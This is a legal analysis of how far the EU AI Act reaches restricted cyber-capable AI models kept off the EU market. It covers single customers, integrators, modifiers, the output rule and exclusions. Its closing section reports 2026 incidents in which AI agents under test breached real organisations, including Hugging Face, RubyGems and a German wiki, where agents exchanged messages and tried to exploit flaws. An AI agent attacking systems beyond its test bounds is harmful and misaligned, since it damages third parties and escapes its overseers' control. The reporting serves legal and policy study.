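A developer that admits fifty hand-picked organisations to its programme, including a bank in Paris, might argue that inviting one bank is not supply on a "market", especially if it did not advertise the programme in Europe and regards the participants as testers. It might also cite copyright law, where the CJEU requires a fairly large number of recipients to find a communication to the public.

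But the AI Act's definition does not mention the public and sets no minimum. In product law, a manufacturer that sells one machine to one customer has placed that machine on the market. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto "a customer's own infrastructure", and the GPAI Guidelines treat a developer as the provider once it supplies a single company in the Union that builds on the model. The testing exception in the *Blue Guide* applies to units still in the production stage and would be difficult to extend to a model that the bank pays for and runs on its real systems.

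One customer is therefore probably enough to count as placing the model on the Union market. The developer would then have to appoint an authorised representative and take on the full set of duties for a single contract. This may seem harsh, but the main duties for a model with systemic risk concern what the model can do, which does not depend on how many customers it has in France.

### A US customer with staff in Europe

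A developer that contracts only with a US company may still be placing its model on the Union market if the company's Irish subsidiary uses it. The developer could argue that it made the agreement in the United States with a US customer. But the definition covers supply for use on the Union market, and the Commission interprets "use" in product law by reference to the intended purpose and to conditions that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. If the contract gives access to the customer's affiliates worldwide and the customer employs thousands of engineers in Dublin, the developer has permitted use in the Union and can easily foresee it. The developer would be in a much stronger position if the contract limited access to US staff, even if one employee occasionally logged in from Ireland.

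The Act could leave a gap if the US parent passed its access on to its subsidiary in breach of the contract. Parent and subsidiary are separate legal persons, so the parent might itself have supplied the model in the Union. In product law, the parent would resemble an importer, but the AI Act defines importers only for AI systems. The parent would not be a provider either, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The GPAI Guidelines shift the provider role to another company only when that company builds the model into a system. The Commission would then have to either hold the developer responsible for a use the developer had forbidden or accept that the model had no provider.

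### Free access for a public agency

A developer might give a public agency free access to a model so that the agency can test it. The lack of payment makes no difference. The developer's better argument is that it has not supplied the model for use, because the agency only wants to find out how dangerous the model is. Accepting this argument also has a practical benefit, because developers would have a reason to refuse European authorities access for testing if it brought all the duties into effect.

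The *Blue Guide*'s exception for pre-production units does not fit well if companies elsewhere already pay for the finished model. An agency may also do more than test the model. If it joins a programme such as Project Glasswing, it may use the model for its intended purpose, as the companies in the programme do, by looking for flaws in the software it depends on.

The terms of access would probably decide the case. If the agreement allowed the agency only to evaluate the model, the developer would have a good argument that it had not placed the model on the market. If the agency could scan its own networks with the model on the same terms as commercial participants, the developer would have supplied it for use in a business-related context, even though the agency is a public body.

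### Downloadable models with a licence that excludes the EU

A developer outside the EU could post a model's parameters in a public repository under a licence that forbids use in the Union, but anyone in Europe could still download them. The developer could rely on *L'Oréal*, under which a website does not target people merely by being accessible to them, and argue that the licence shows the offer is for others. It could also point out that the Commission accepts a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion of the Union market in the GPAI Guidelines without requiring a technical barrier.

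However, that part of the Guidelines determines who the provider is when another company builds the model into a product for the EU. It does not establish that a licence keeps the model itself off the market. The sellers in *L'Oréal* also had to ship the goods and could refuse to send them to Europe, whereas a repository completes a download automatically. The licence term is similar to the visitors' declaration in the Anne Frank case, which worked only if people were honest.

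If the repository lets developers block EU addresses and the developer chooses not to, the Commission would have a good case that the model is on the Union market. A court could still disagree, since *L'Oréal* concerned trade marks and *Anne Frank Fonds* concerned copyright.

The licence could also disqualify the developer from an exemption. The Act relieves providers of free and open-source models of some documentation duties and of the need for an authorised representative. For this exemption, the European Commission accepts only licences that let people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model. It allows safety restrictions that are proportionate and do not discriminate, but a ban on all users in the EU would probably fail this test. If the licence did not keep the model off the market, the developer would have all the ordinary duties. This matters only for less capable models,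 since the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Mythos in April and May 2026

Early reports suggest that Anthropic had not supplied Mythos Preview in the EU. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that the European Commission said on 17 April that the company's cybersecurity models were not yet available there. POLITICO interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. On 11 May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with the company.

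This evidence is inconclusive because most of it concerns public bodies. Anthropic had not named around 40 of the organisations with access, and some of these could have been European. Launch partners such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft also have large operations in the EU, and their contracts may have allowed staff there to use the model. Based on public information, Mythos Preview was probably not on the Union market in these two months, but the contracts could show otherwise.

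Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its cyber model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments and businesses. Supplying the businesses would meet the definition of placing on the market, so OpenAI would have little basis for denying that the Act applied to the model.

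The Commission did not take a clear position on whether the Act applied to Mythos. In April, Regnier told reporters that the Code of Practice includes an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Taken literally, this would cover a withheld model. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, and Regnier may have meant the risk assessment that signatories complete before a release. He also told POLITICO that the Commission was examining the possible implications under EU law, which suggests it had not yet reached a conclusion.

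In May, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the office would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". He did not explain how those powers would apply to a model that was not available in the EU. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market, and that the company would otherwise have binding obligations.

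### Mythos since June 2026

The position became less clear in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic extended the programme to more than fifteen countries. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave a European Parliament committee the same number on 14 July. ENISA is the only participant in the EU named in these accounts.

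The programme included more than fifteen countries, so it seems likely that at least one company in the EU took part, and one would probably be enough. ENISA's membership is weaker evidence, because much depends on whether its agreement covered ordinary use or only testing. If Anthropic had already made ENISA a firm offer of access for ordinary use, that offer might count as supply, since the *Blue Guide* counts offers of finished products.

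Newman (2026) reports that in mid-June the US government barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It later lifted the restrictions, and ENISA received access to Mythos 5 in September. If Anthropic had placed a model on the Union market before the US order, the order interrupted supply but did not undo the placement. If nobody in the EU had access yet, it only postponed the question of placement.

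The arguments for placement have since become much stronger. If Anthropic accepts companies in the EU into the vetted access tiers it opened in October, it is offering the model there, and it would place the model on the market with its first confirmed customer.

Claude Mythos 5.2 may be on the Union market even without such a customer, because it shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2. The US order in June also barred foreigners from Fable 5, which suggests Anthropic had been offering Fable abroad. If customers in the EU can use Fable 5.2, Anthropic has arguably placed the shared model on the market, and Anthropic's duties would also cover Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards.

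Anthropic could correctly reply that European customers of Fable cannot use the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. But the Commission does not regard even later fine-tuning by the same developer as creating a new model, and changing safeguards is usually a smaller step. This reading is not binding, but it is probably the Commission's best argument on the current models. The argument would not apply to Mythos Preview unless that model shared its main training run with one already on sale in the EU.

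### Training abroad and the copyright duty

The Act's copyright rules depend on whether a model is placed on the Union market. A provider of a GPAI model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining. According to Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the Union market should meet this obligation, wherever the copying for its training took place. A developer that trained its model entirely in Texas would therefore need a policy covering that training if it placed the model on the Union market.

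The AI Act requires developers to respect copyright opt-outs even for conduct outside the EU, but only once the model enters the Union market. The recital justifies this on grounds of fair competition, since no provider should gain an advantage in that market by applying lower copyright standards. A model absent from the market gives its developer no such advantage, so it makes sense for the rule not to cover it.

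This reasoning does not work for cyber risk, because a stolen model can do harm in the Union even if nobody there can buy it. Lawmakers still made the safety duties for the most capable models depend on the same condition as the copyright duty.

### Withholding a model to avoid the duties

The condition gives developers a reason to keep their models off the Union market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". It includes ways of staying outside the Act's scope among the strategies companies might use. The simplest is not to sell in the Union, which is plainly lawful.

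A developer that keeps a model out of the EU also gives up its sales there. That is a large loss for a general chatbot, but a much smaller one for a cyber model with a few dozen customers, most of them American, at least in the early months. The model is also likely to be most dangerous in those months, because defenders have had little time to repair the flaws it can find. A developer could sell in the United States for half a year and enter the EU once competitors had caught up, avoiding the duties on outside evaluation and incident reporting when they mattered most.

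Keeping the model out of the Union has more drawbacks for the developer as it admits more customers. European banks and software companies would buy from a competitor, and OpenAI was already sharing its cyber model with European businesses in May. To exclude the Union properly, the developer would also have to forbid US customers to build the model into products they sell in Europe, which some would resent.

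The savings may also be modest. Anthropic has signed the Code and therefore needs staff and procedures for its other models in the EU, so covering one more would cost less than starting from nothing. By keeping the model out, it would still avoid having to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards and report its risk assessment to the AI Office. A company worried about leaks might care more about this than about the money.

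There is no good evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos to escape the Act. The company cited the danger of misuse, and Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted the best outside testers while limiting leaks and "bureaucratic drag". Limiting bureaucratic drag comes closest to an avoidance motive, but it concerns the burden of working with officials more than the legal duties. Article 3(9) does not refer to motive, so a developer that keeps a model out of the EU to avoid the duties is in the same legal position as one that does so out of caution.

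## Products and outputs sold into the Union from a model kept out of it

Even if a developer refuses every customer in the EU, another company may sell products or results from its model there. A firm in Texas could build the model into a product and sell that product in Germany. This would bring the model into the EU, so the Act's chapter on models can apply. The firm could also run the model in Texas and sell German clients only the results, in which case a separate rule on output determines whether the Act covers anyone.

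### A model inside another company's product

According to *Recital 97*, the rules for GPAI models still apply when a model is part of an AI system. A developer that builds its own model into its own system and supplies that system in the Union therefore also places the model on the market. For example, if Anthropic sold Claude Security in France, it would be placing the underlying model on the Union market, even if French customers could not send requests to the model directly.

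The recital is less specific about a model that another company builds into its product. The GPAI Guidelines (European Commission, 2025) cover this case. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the Union to an integrator, a company that builds the model into its own AI system. If the integrator then sells the system in the Union, the Commission considers that the model enters the Union market too. The developer is by default the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe.

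For example, a security company in Austin might license a restricted model under a US contract, build a code scanner on it and sell the scanner to a Dutch retailer. That sale would give the model's developer all the duties of a GPAI provider, and the Austin company would be the provider of the scanner. The developer might not know about the sale, but it would already be late in appointing an authorised representative.

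The Commission's reason for this rule is that all GPAI models used in the Union should comply with the Act. Without the rule, a developer could avoid the Act's chapter on models by selling through American intermediaries, even while products containing its model were sold across Europe. The Act's definition of a provider only partly supports the rule, because a provider must both develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market. In the example, the developer built the model, but the Austin company arguably placed it on the market. Holding the developer responsible still seems reasonable if it let its customer sell anywhere.

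### Excluding the Union market

The developer can avoid being regarded as the model's provider by excluding the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover integration into systems that others intend to supply in the Union. If an integrator sells its system in the Union anyway, the Commission regards the integrator as the provider of the model.

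The Commission does not specify what form the exclusion must take. A contract term that bars customers from using the model, or selling products that contain it, in the Union would probably be enough. A help page listing the countries where customers can open an account is weaker evidence, because it does not cover products.

A US export order is a harder case. If the government forbids foreign access for a few weeks, the developer may see no need to change its contracts, and an American integrator might then sell a product containing the model in Europe, perhaps in breach of the order. The developer could argue that everyone knew the model was unavailable to Europeans. But the Guidelines refer to an exclusion by the developer, and a government order may not count as one, particularly if the developer has said it hopes to resume foreign sales.

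The Commission could also argue that an exclusion is no longer unequivocal if the developer learns that the Austin company has a Dutch customer and continues to supply the model. The Guidelines do not require developers to monitor their customers' sales, so a developer that does not know about such a customer can probably still rely on its exclusion. A developer that accepts a bank in Paris as a customer can hardly claim to have excluded the Union, whatever it writes in its contracts with other companies.

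### What an integrator can do about a model it did not train

An integrator that becomes the provider takes on duties that lawmakers wrote for the company that trained the model. The technical documentation has to cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results, according to a LexBlog summary of the rules. The integrator would also take on the copyright policy, the training summary and, for a model with systemic risk, the safety and security duties.

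An integrator that reaches the model through an API can test it with hostile prompts, watch how its own customers use the product, add filters, close suspicious accounts and report incidents. But it cannot describe training data it has never seen, protect parameters stored on the developer's servers, or give outside evaluators a version with fewer safeguards.

The integrator would need the developer's help but would have no right to it under the Act. GPAI providers must give information to companies that build on their models, but a developer that has excluded the Union is not a provider. The integrator could ask for this information in its contract, though a developer that excluded the Union to avoid documentation work has little reason to do it for a customer.

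Most integrators would therefore probably stay out of Europe or switch to a model whose developer accepts the provider role. For a small scanner company with annual sales of €10 million, the €15 million ceiling on fines exceeds a year's revenue, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

A court might not agree that the integrator is the provider. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the integrator has done neither. The Commission can point to its aim of having a responsible company for every model in use in the Union, but its Guidelines cannot change the definition. If the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's view, it might conclude that the developer remained the provider despite its contract terms, or that the model had no provider at all. The first outcome would make it much harder to keep a model out of the EU by contract,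 and the second would leave a large gap in the Act's coverage.

### Companies that modify the model

A company that modifies a model can also become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission applies this only to changes that significantly alter the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

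If modifiers cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model took to train, and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other GPAI models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a restricted cyber model, and a security firm fine-tunes it on a large collection of exploits with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The ordinary threshold is a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm used a quarter of that amount, so it does not become a provider. But if the developer keeps its figure secret and the firm cannot estimate it, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the firm becomes a provider because it has exceeded it. The firm can avoid this with a credible estimate, and the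 Guidelines include methods for making one.

Few companies use this much compute to modify a model, as the Commission acknowledges. A firm could remove a model's safeguards or improve its hacking ability with a small fraction of that compute. The Commission could still argue that such a firm had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the compute criterion is only indicative. It has not explained when it would do so, and most firms will probably rely on the compute threshold.

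It is not always clear who modifies a hosted model. The customer may supply the training examples while the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own computers. According to the Guidelines, control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The developer of a restricted model usually keeps that control, so it could well count as the modifier even when the customer requested and paid for the changes.

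Modifiers have narrower duties than integrators in one respect. A modifier's technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the modification and the data used for it, although a modifier of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models. The Guidelines set no similar limit on documentation for an integrator that becomes the provider because the developer has excluded the Union. Read literally, they would require a company that changed nothing to document the whole model, while a company that spent 10^25 FLOP on changing it would document only its changes. This difference makes some sense if another provider has already documented the original model, but not if the developer has excluded the Union and nobody has documented it.

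### When only the results enter the Union

If only an AI system's output enters the Union, the relevant provision is Article 2(1)(c), the output rule. It covers providers and deployers in third countries when someone uses the system's output in the Union.

Recital 22 gives the example of a company in the Union that hires a company abroad to carry out an activity with an AI system that would be high-risk under the Act. The foreign company processes data from the Union and sends back the results, but the system never enters the Union. A bank in Madrid, for instance, could have loan applicants scored this way by a system that does not meet the EU's requirements. The rule's stated aims are to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the Union.

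The Act does not define "output", but its definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. A cyber model's written report on a flaw would be content, as would code that exploits or repairs the flaw. A ranking of which flaws to fix first would be a recommendation.

The output rule does not fit well with the Act's definition of "provider". A provider of an AI system is someone who places it on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both as happening in the Union. Read literally, that definition excludes a company that has done neither, so the output rule would cover no providers that point (a) did not already cover. Courts would probably read "provider" more broadly here, since Recital 22 expressly refers to systems that are not on the market, in service or in use in the Union.

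### Whether the output rule covers models

The wording of *Article 2* favours a narrow answer. Point (a) names both AI systems and GPAI models, but point (c) names only AI systems, so lawmakers distinguished between the two in the same paragraph. Recital 22 also discusses only systems.

Commentators disagree on whether the rule covers GPAI models. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* (Bartylla) states that it does not. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) discusses the rule among the arguments for applying the Act to AI systems, not among those for GPAI models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as covering both systems and GPAI models whose outputs are used in the EU, but does so in an introductory summary and does not argue the point there.

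The best argument for the broader reading is that a model only produces output as part of a system, and under Recital 97 the rules for models still apply when a model forms part of a system. But under the same recital, providers' obligations begin once their models are on the market, and it would be odd to use the recital to remove its own condition. One could also argue that risks from the most capable models cross borders whether or not anyone sells them in Europe. That may be a good reason to amend the Act, but a court would be reluctant to impose duties backed by large fines on companies the text does not mention.

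The narrower reading is therefore more convincing. Under it, the output rule would not require a US developer that sells reports or an AI agent abroad to evaluate the underlying model or reduce its risks.

### Intention and the place of use

Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but the article does not mention intention. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) calls the difference material and notes that a provider or deployer outside the EU seems to be covered whether or not it intended the output to reach the EU. Because the phrase appears only in a recital, a court can use it to interpret the article but not to add a condition to it.

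Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at the University of Marburg, thinks the dispute has little practical importance. The European Parliament had included intention in the operative text, and the negotiators later moved it to the recital. He argues that the relevant intention must be that of the deployer or another user, not the provider, because providers generally do not care where the output goes. He thinks it should be enough for that person to know that they are using the output in the EU, which few users would not know.

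The meaning of "used" is more difficult. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) lists it among the questions that still need careful interpretation. Bartylla distinguishes two situations. In the first, which he calls AI-outsourcing, a company abroad runs the system for someone in the EU, as in Recital 22. In his view, the recipient uses the output in the EU if the company would have placed the system on the Union market by supplying the system itself to the recipient.

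In AI-offshoring, the company abroad uses the system for its own purposes, for example to assess applicants for a job in the EU. It might seem natural to ask whether the system creates a risk for someone in the EU, but Bartylla rejects this as a general test. He proposes three steps:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. Software that regulates the temperature of a server farm in Canada has its output used only in Canada, even if hospitals in the EU depend on the servers.
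2. If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the territorial scope of that law decides. EU data protection law, for instance, can apply to a foreign company that plans to offer services to people in the Union.
3. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

Bartylla argues that his reliance on other EU laws preserves the compromises lawmakers made in them. Banking rules, for example, do not apply if a customer in the EU approaches a foreign bank on their own initiative. He also argues that making a person's location decisive under the output rule would undo a limit Parliament set while drafting point (g) of the Act, which covers "affected persons that are located in the Union". Parliament had limited this provision to systems already on the Union market or in service there, so that a person's location alone would not bring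 a foreign company under the Act.

His test is hard to apply because it requires deciding which other law addresses "essentially similar" risks. Data protection law, product law and criminal law could all apply to a cyber operation, and their territorial scopes differ. Still, the test is more predictable than asking whether anyone in Europe faces some risk.

Bartylla adds a limit based on the principle of proportionality in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The person who uses the output triggers the rule, but the provider bears most of the consequences. He considers this disproportionate if the provider has done everything reasonable to prevent its system's output from being used in the EU, such as adding warnings. The Act contains no such exception, so a provider would have to persuade a court to recognise it.

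Vetting customers would not necessarily be enough for a developer to rely on Bartylla's limit. A developer might admit only trusted American companies but be happy for them to sell reports to European clients. It would need to show that it tried to stop the output from reaching the EU, for example by forbidding such sales and acting on breaches. A contract could keep the model out of the EU without restricting where its output is sold.

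### Few duties for most cyber tools

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* list no duties for systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories, so the output rule has little effect on them. One small exception is the duty of all providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, which the amendments of July 2026 softened but did not remove.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain products and safety components covered by EU product law, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. Okoro and Radeljić point out that a bank's cybersecurity tools are not automatically high-risk. The nearest category is safety components of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity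 do not qualify. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

The list of prohibited practices does not include hacking either. It covers practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and in July 2026 lawmakers added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The new prohibition applies to systems intended for that purpose and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for AI agents that lack adequate safeguards against breaking into networks, but they left cyber offence to the chapter on models.

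Transparency duties are more likely to apply, though they don't prevent cyberattacks. Providers of chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate content must make that content detectable as AI-generated.

### A vulnerability report for a French bank

Suppose a US security firm builds a scanner on a restricted model, runs it in Virginia on source code from a bank in Paris, and sends the bank a report on the flaws. This is the kind of outsourcing that Recital 22 describes, except that the scanner is not high-risk. If the firm had supplied the bank with the scanner instead of the report, it would have placed the scanner on the Union market, so under Bartylla's test the bank uses the output in the EU. The firm also knows that its client is French, so it clearly intends the report to be used in the EU.

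The Act would then cover the firm as both provider and deployer of the scanner, but the firm would have little to do beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy and perhaps making the report's text detectable as AI-generated. The bank is probably not a deployer, because it receives only the report and does not operate the scanner, but it may have more influence over the firm than the Act does. Okoro and Radeljić describe how EU clients can pass on requirements through questionnaires, audit clauses and warranties, and a bank could demand evidence of testing that the Act does not require for this scanner.

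The report would create no duties for the model's developer, because the output rule covers only systems. If the security firm sold the scanner instead of a report, the model would enter the Union market as part of a product, and either the developer or the firm would have to meet the full set of duties for the model. Companies can avoid those duties by running the scanner themselves and sending customers only the results, which gives them an incentive to sell scanning as a service.

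A developer that sold such reports directly would have a weaker argument that its model falls outside the Act than one that left the sales to an independent firm. In the GPAI Guidelines, the Commission gives an example in which a model counts as placed on the market because its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. The example does not mention the Union market, but a paying client in Paris would provide that connection. If Anthropic ran Mythos on the bank's code and charged for the results, the Commission could argue that this alone had brought the model under the Act.

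### A patch for European customers and the Cyber Resilience Act

A US software vendor might use a restricted model to find a flaw in its product and write a patch, then send it to all its customers, including thousands in the EU. The patch contains AI-written code but not the model, so the vendor has not integrated the model into a product and the rules on integrators do not apply.

It is less clear whether customers in the EU "use" the output of the AI system. Literally, they do, because the code runs on their computers. The vendor could reply that it used the output itself in the United States, when its engineers reviewed the code and added it to the product, and that customers use its software. One practical reason to favor the vendor's view is that programmers everywhere now write code with AI, so if every program containing some of that code counted, the output rule would cover most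 of the world's software companies.

Bartylla's test might still bring the vendor under the AI Act. Because the vendor uses the system for its own purposes, the result depends on whether another EU law covers the activity. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software on the Union market, and the vendor sells there. Even so, the AI Act would add almost nothing to the vendor's duties, because a tool for writing patches is neither prohibited nor high-risk. The patch would create no duties for the model's developer.

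The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, matters much more to the vendor. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is and whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Manufacturers must design products with security that matches the risks, supply them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally fix flaws through free security updates for at least five years. These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to national authorities and ENISA within 24 hours. The AI Act leaves these product rules in place.

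Access to a restricted model could make these duties more demanding in practice. If a model finds 200 exploitable flaws in a program, the manufacturer knows about them and, once the main requirements apply, cannot lawfully put a new version on the EU market with those flaws in it. A competitor without access to the model may have just as many flaws in its program without knowing about them. The law still requires the competitor to test its products regularly, but not to use the best model available.

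### Scanning European networks from abroad

A US company might use an AI agent on computers in Virginia to scan the networks of European firms. If a European firm has hired the company, the analysis is the same as for the bank's report. But it might instead scan thousands of European firms on its own initiative and sell security ratings to American insurers, who use them in the United States. The European firms may never learn of the ratings.

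The output rule could still apply because of what the agent does during the scan. Under the Act, an AI system's outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a command that the agent sends to a server in Lyon is arguably an output that takes effect there. Bartylla's rule for physical environments, which depends on the place that the system controls, supports this reading. But he does not apply his rule to networks, and a company that only reads public information from a server controls very little. The argument is stronger if the agent tries to exploit the flaws it finds.

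If the rule applies, the Act covers the company as the agent's deployer, and also as its provider if the company built the agent. As with the scanner, the Act would require little of the company. Whether the company may probe the networks depends mainly on national criminal law on unauthorised access, which a 2013 EU directive has partly harmonised, and on data protection law if the scan collects personal data.

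The answer changes if a government does the scanning. Article 2 excludes from the Act any AI system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses it. The text does not limit the exclusion to the national security of EU countries, so it would also cover a private contractor that scans European networks solely for a US intelligence agency. A separate sentence excludes systems outside the Union whose output is used in the Union exclusively for these purposes, for example when the French armed forces use a US military list of vulnerable servers to protect their own networks.

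The word "exclusively" limits these exclusions. A company that sells the same scanning service to a defence ministry and to supermarkets can rely on the exclusion only for the ministry's use. The exclusions also mention only AI systems, so a developer that supplied a GPAI model to a defence ministry in the EU might have to rely on the Act's more general statement that it does not affect member states' competences in national security. That statement probably would not relieve the developer of its duties for a model that it also sold to companies in the EU.

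Article 2(4) contains a narrower exclusion for public authorities in third countries and for international organisations. It applies when they use AI systems under international cooperation or agreements with the Union or its members on law enforcement and judicial matters, and only if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The FBI could rely on this exclusion if it used a restricted model to analyse a criminal group's servers and passed the results to Europol under such an agreement. Under Recital 22, the exclusion may also cover organisations that a third country entrusts with specific tasks supporting this work. The European authorities that receive the results must still use them lawfully. A US agency that only emailed a warning to a hospital in Utrecht would probably fall outside the exclusion, but the Act would require almost nothing of the agency.

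### An attack on a hospital in the Union

In the last case, a criminal group outside the EU uses a restricted model to break into a hospital in Kraków and encrypt its records. The group might have misused a vetted company's access or stolen a copy of the model. Either way, the group uses an AI system under its own authority and for profit, so it meets the definition of a deployer. A teenager who attacked the hospital for fun might not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

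The output rule probably covers the group, because its code runs on the hospital's computers, the patients are in Poland and the group intended both. But the Act does not forbid deployers from hacking, and a ransomware group is unlikely to comply with the duty to train its staff in AI literacy. The relevant law here is Polish criminal law. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it.

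If the group used an AI agent built by a legitimate US company, the output rule might apply to that company as the agent's provider. The company could object that it never intended the agent's output to reach a Polish hospital. Bartylla would reject this objection because he counts the attackers' intention, but his proportionality limit would protect the company if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent such use. The company may not need this defence, since the Act does not require the provider of an ordinary security agent to prevent attacks. If the group stole the model and built its own agent, the system would have no legitimate provider to hold responsible.

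The Act's chapter on models does not apply to a developer that has kept its model off the Union market, including as part of other companies' products, even if someone uses the model to hack systems in the Union. The uncertainty CMS saw about such attacks therefore mainly concerns the output rule and AI systems. As written, the Act does not require the developer to assess, reduce or report the risk of such an attack.

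The same developer would probably have all of these duties if it had even one paying customer in the EU, such as a software company in Lisbon. It would have had to assess the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure before the sale, protect the model against theft and report the serious incident in Kraków to the AI Office. These duties would apply even if the Lisbon company had nothing to do with the attack and the criminals had obtained the model from a customer in the United States.

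## Models in internal use or testing that affect the Union

A model can do damage in Europe even if its developer is still testing it internally or lets only its own staff use it. In 2026 several developers admitted that AI agents they were testing or training had reached the systems of other organisations, and at least two of these incidents had a link to the EU.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI had been measuring the offensive cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model in an internal test. It said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according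 to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

Anthropic disclosed over the summer that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg reports that the Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, which it treated as part of the exercise, during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It is unclear whether any of the three is European.

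Two earlier incidents involved OpenAI agents outside these cyber tests. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

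The clearest link with the EU is DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, OpenAI's agents left results, links and answers there for one another. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of these agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site.

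A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but filed no report on RubyGems. Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the German site incident, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, states that it did. Infobae and The Next Web attribute the confirmation that OpenAI filed a report to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier. Infobae's quotation from him does not name the incident, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

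### Testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on AI systems and models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service. Pistillo points out that this covers work on a model, not work that people do with it. On his reading, the exemption ends when a company's engineers start using the finished model in their jobs. It is less clear whether the exemption covers all the earlier stages or only some of them, from planning and experiments through the large pre-training run to further training to improve the model's behaviour.

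A cyber test of an unreleased model would seem to fall under the Act's exemption for testing. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside Hugging Face's live systems was operating in such conditions. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses "real-world conditions" for temporary trials outside the laboratory that involve human participants and prior approval from the authorities. OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment. A company that deliberately sent an agent to attack live websites would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

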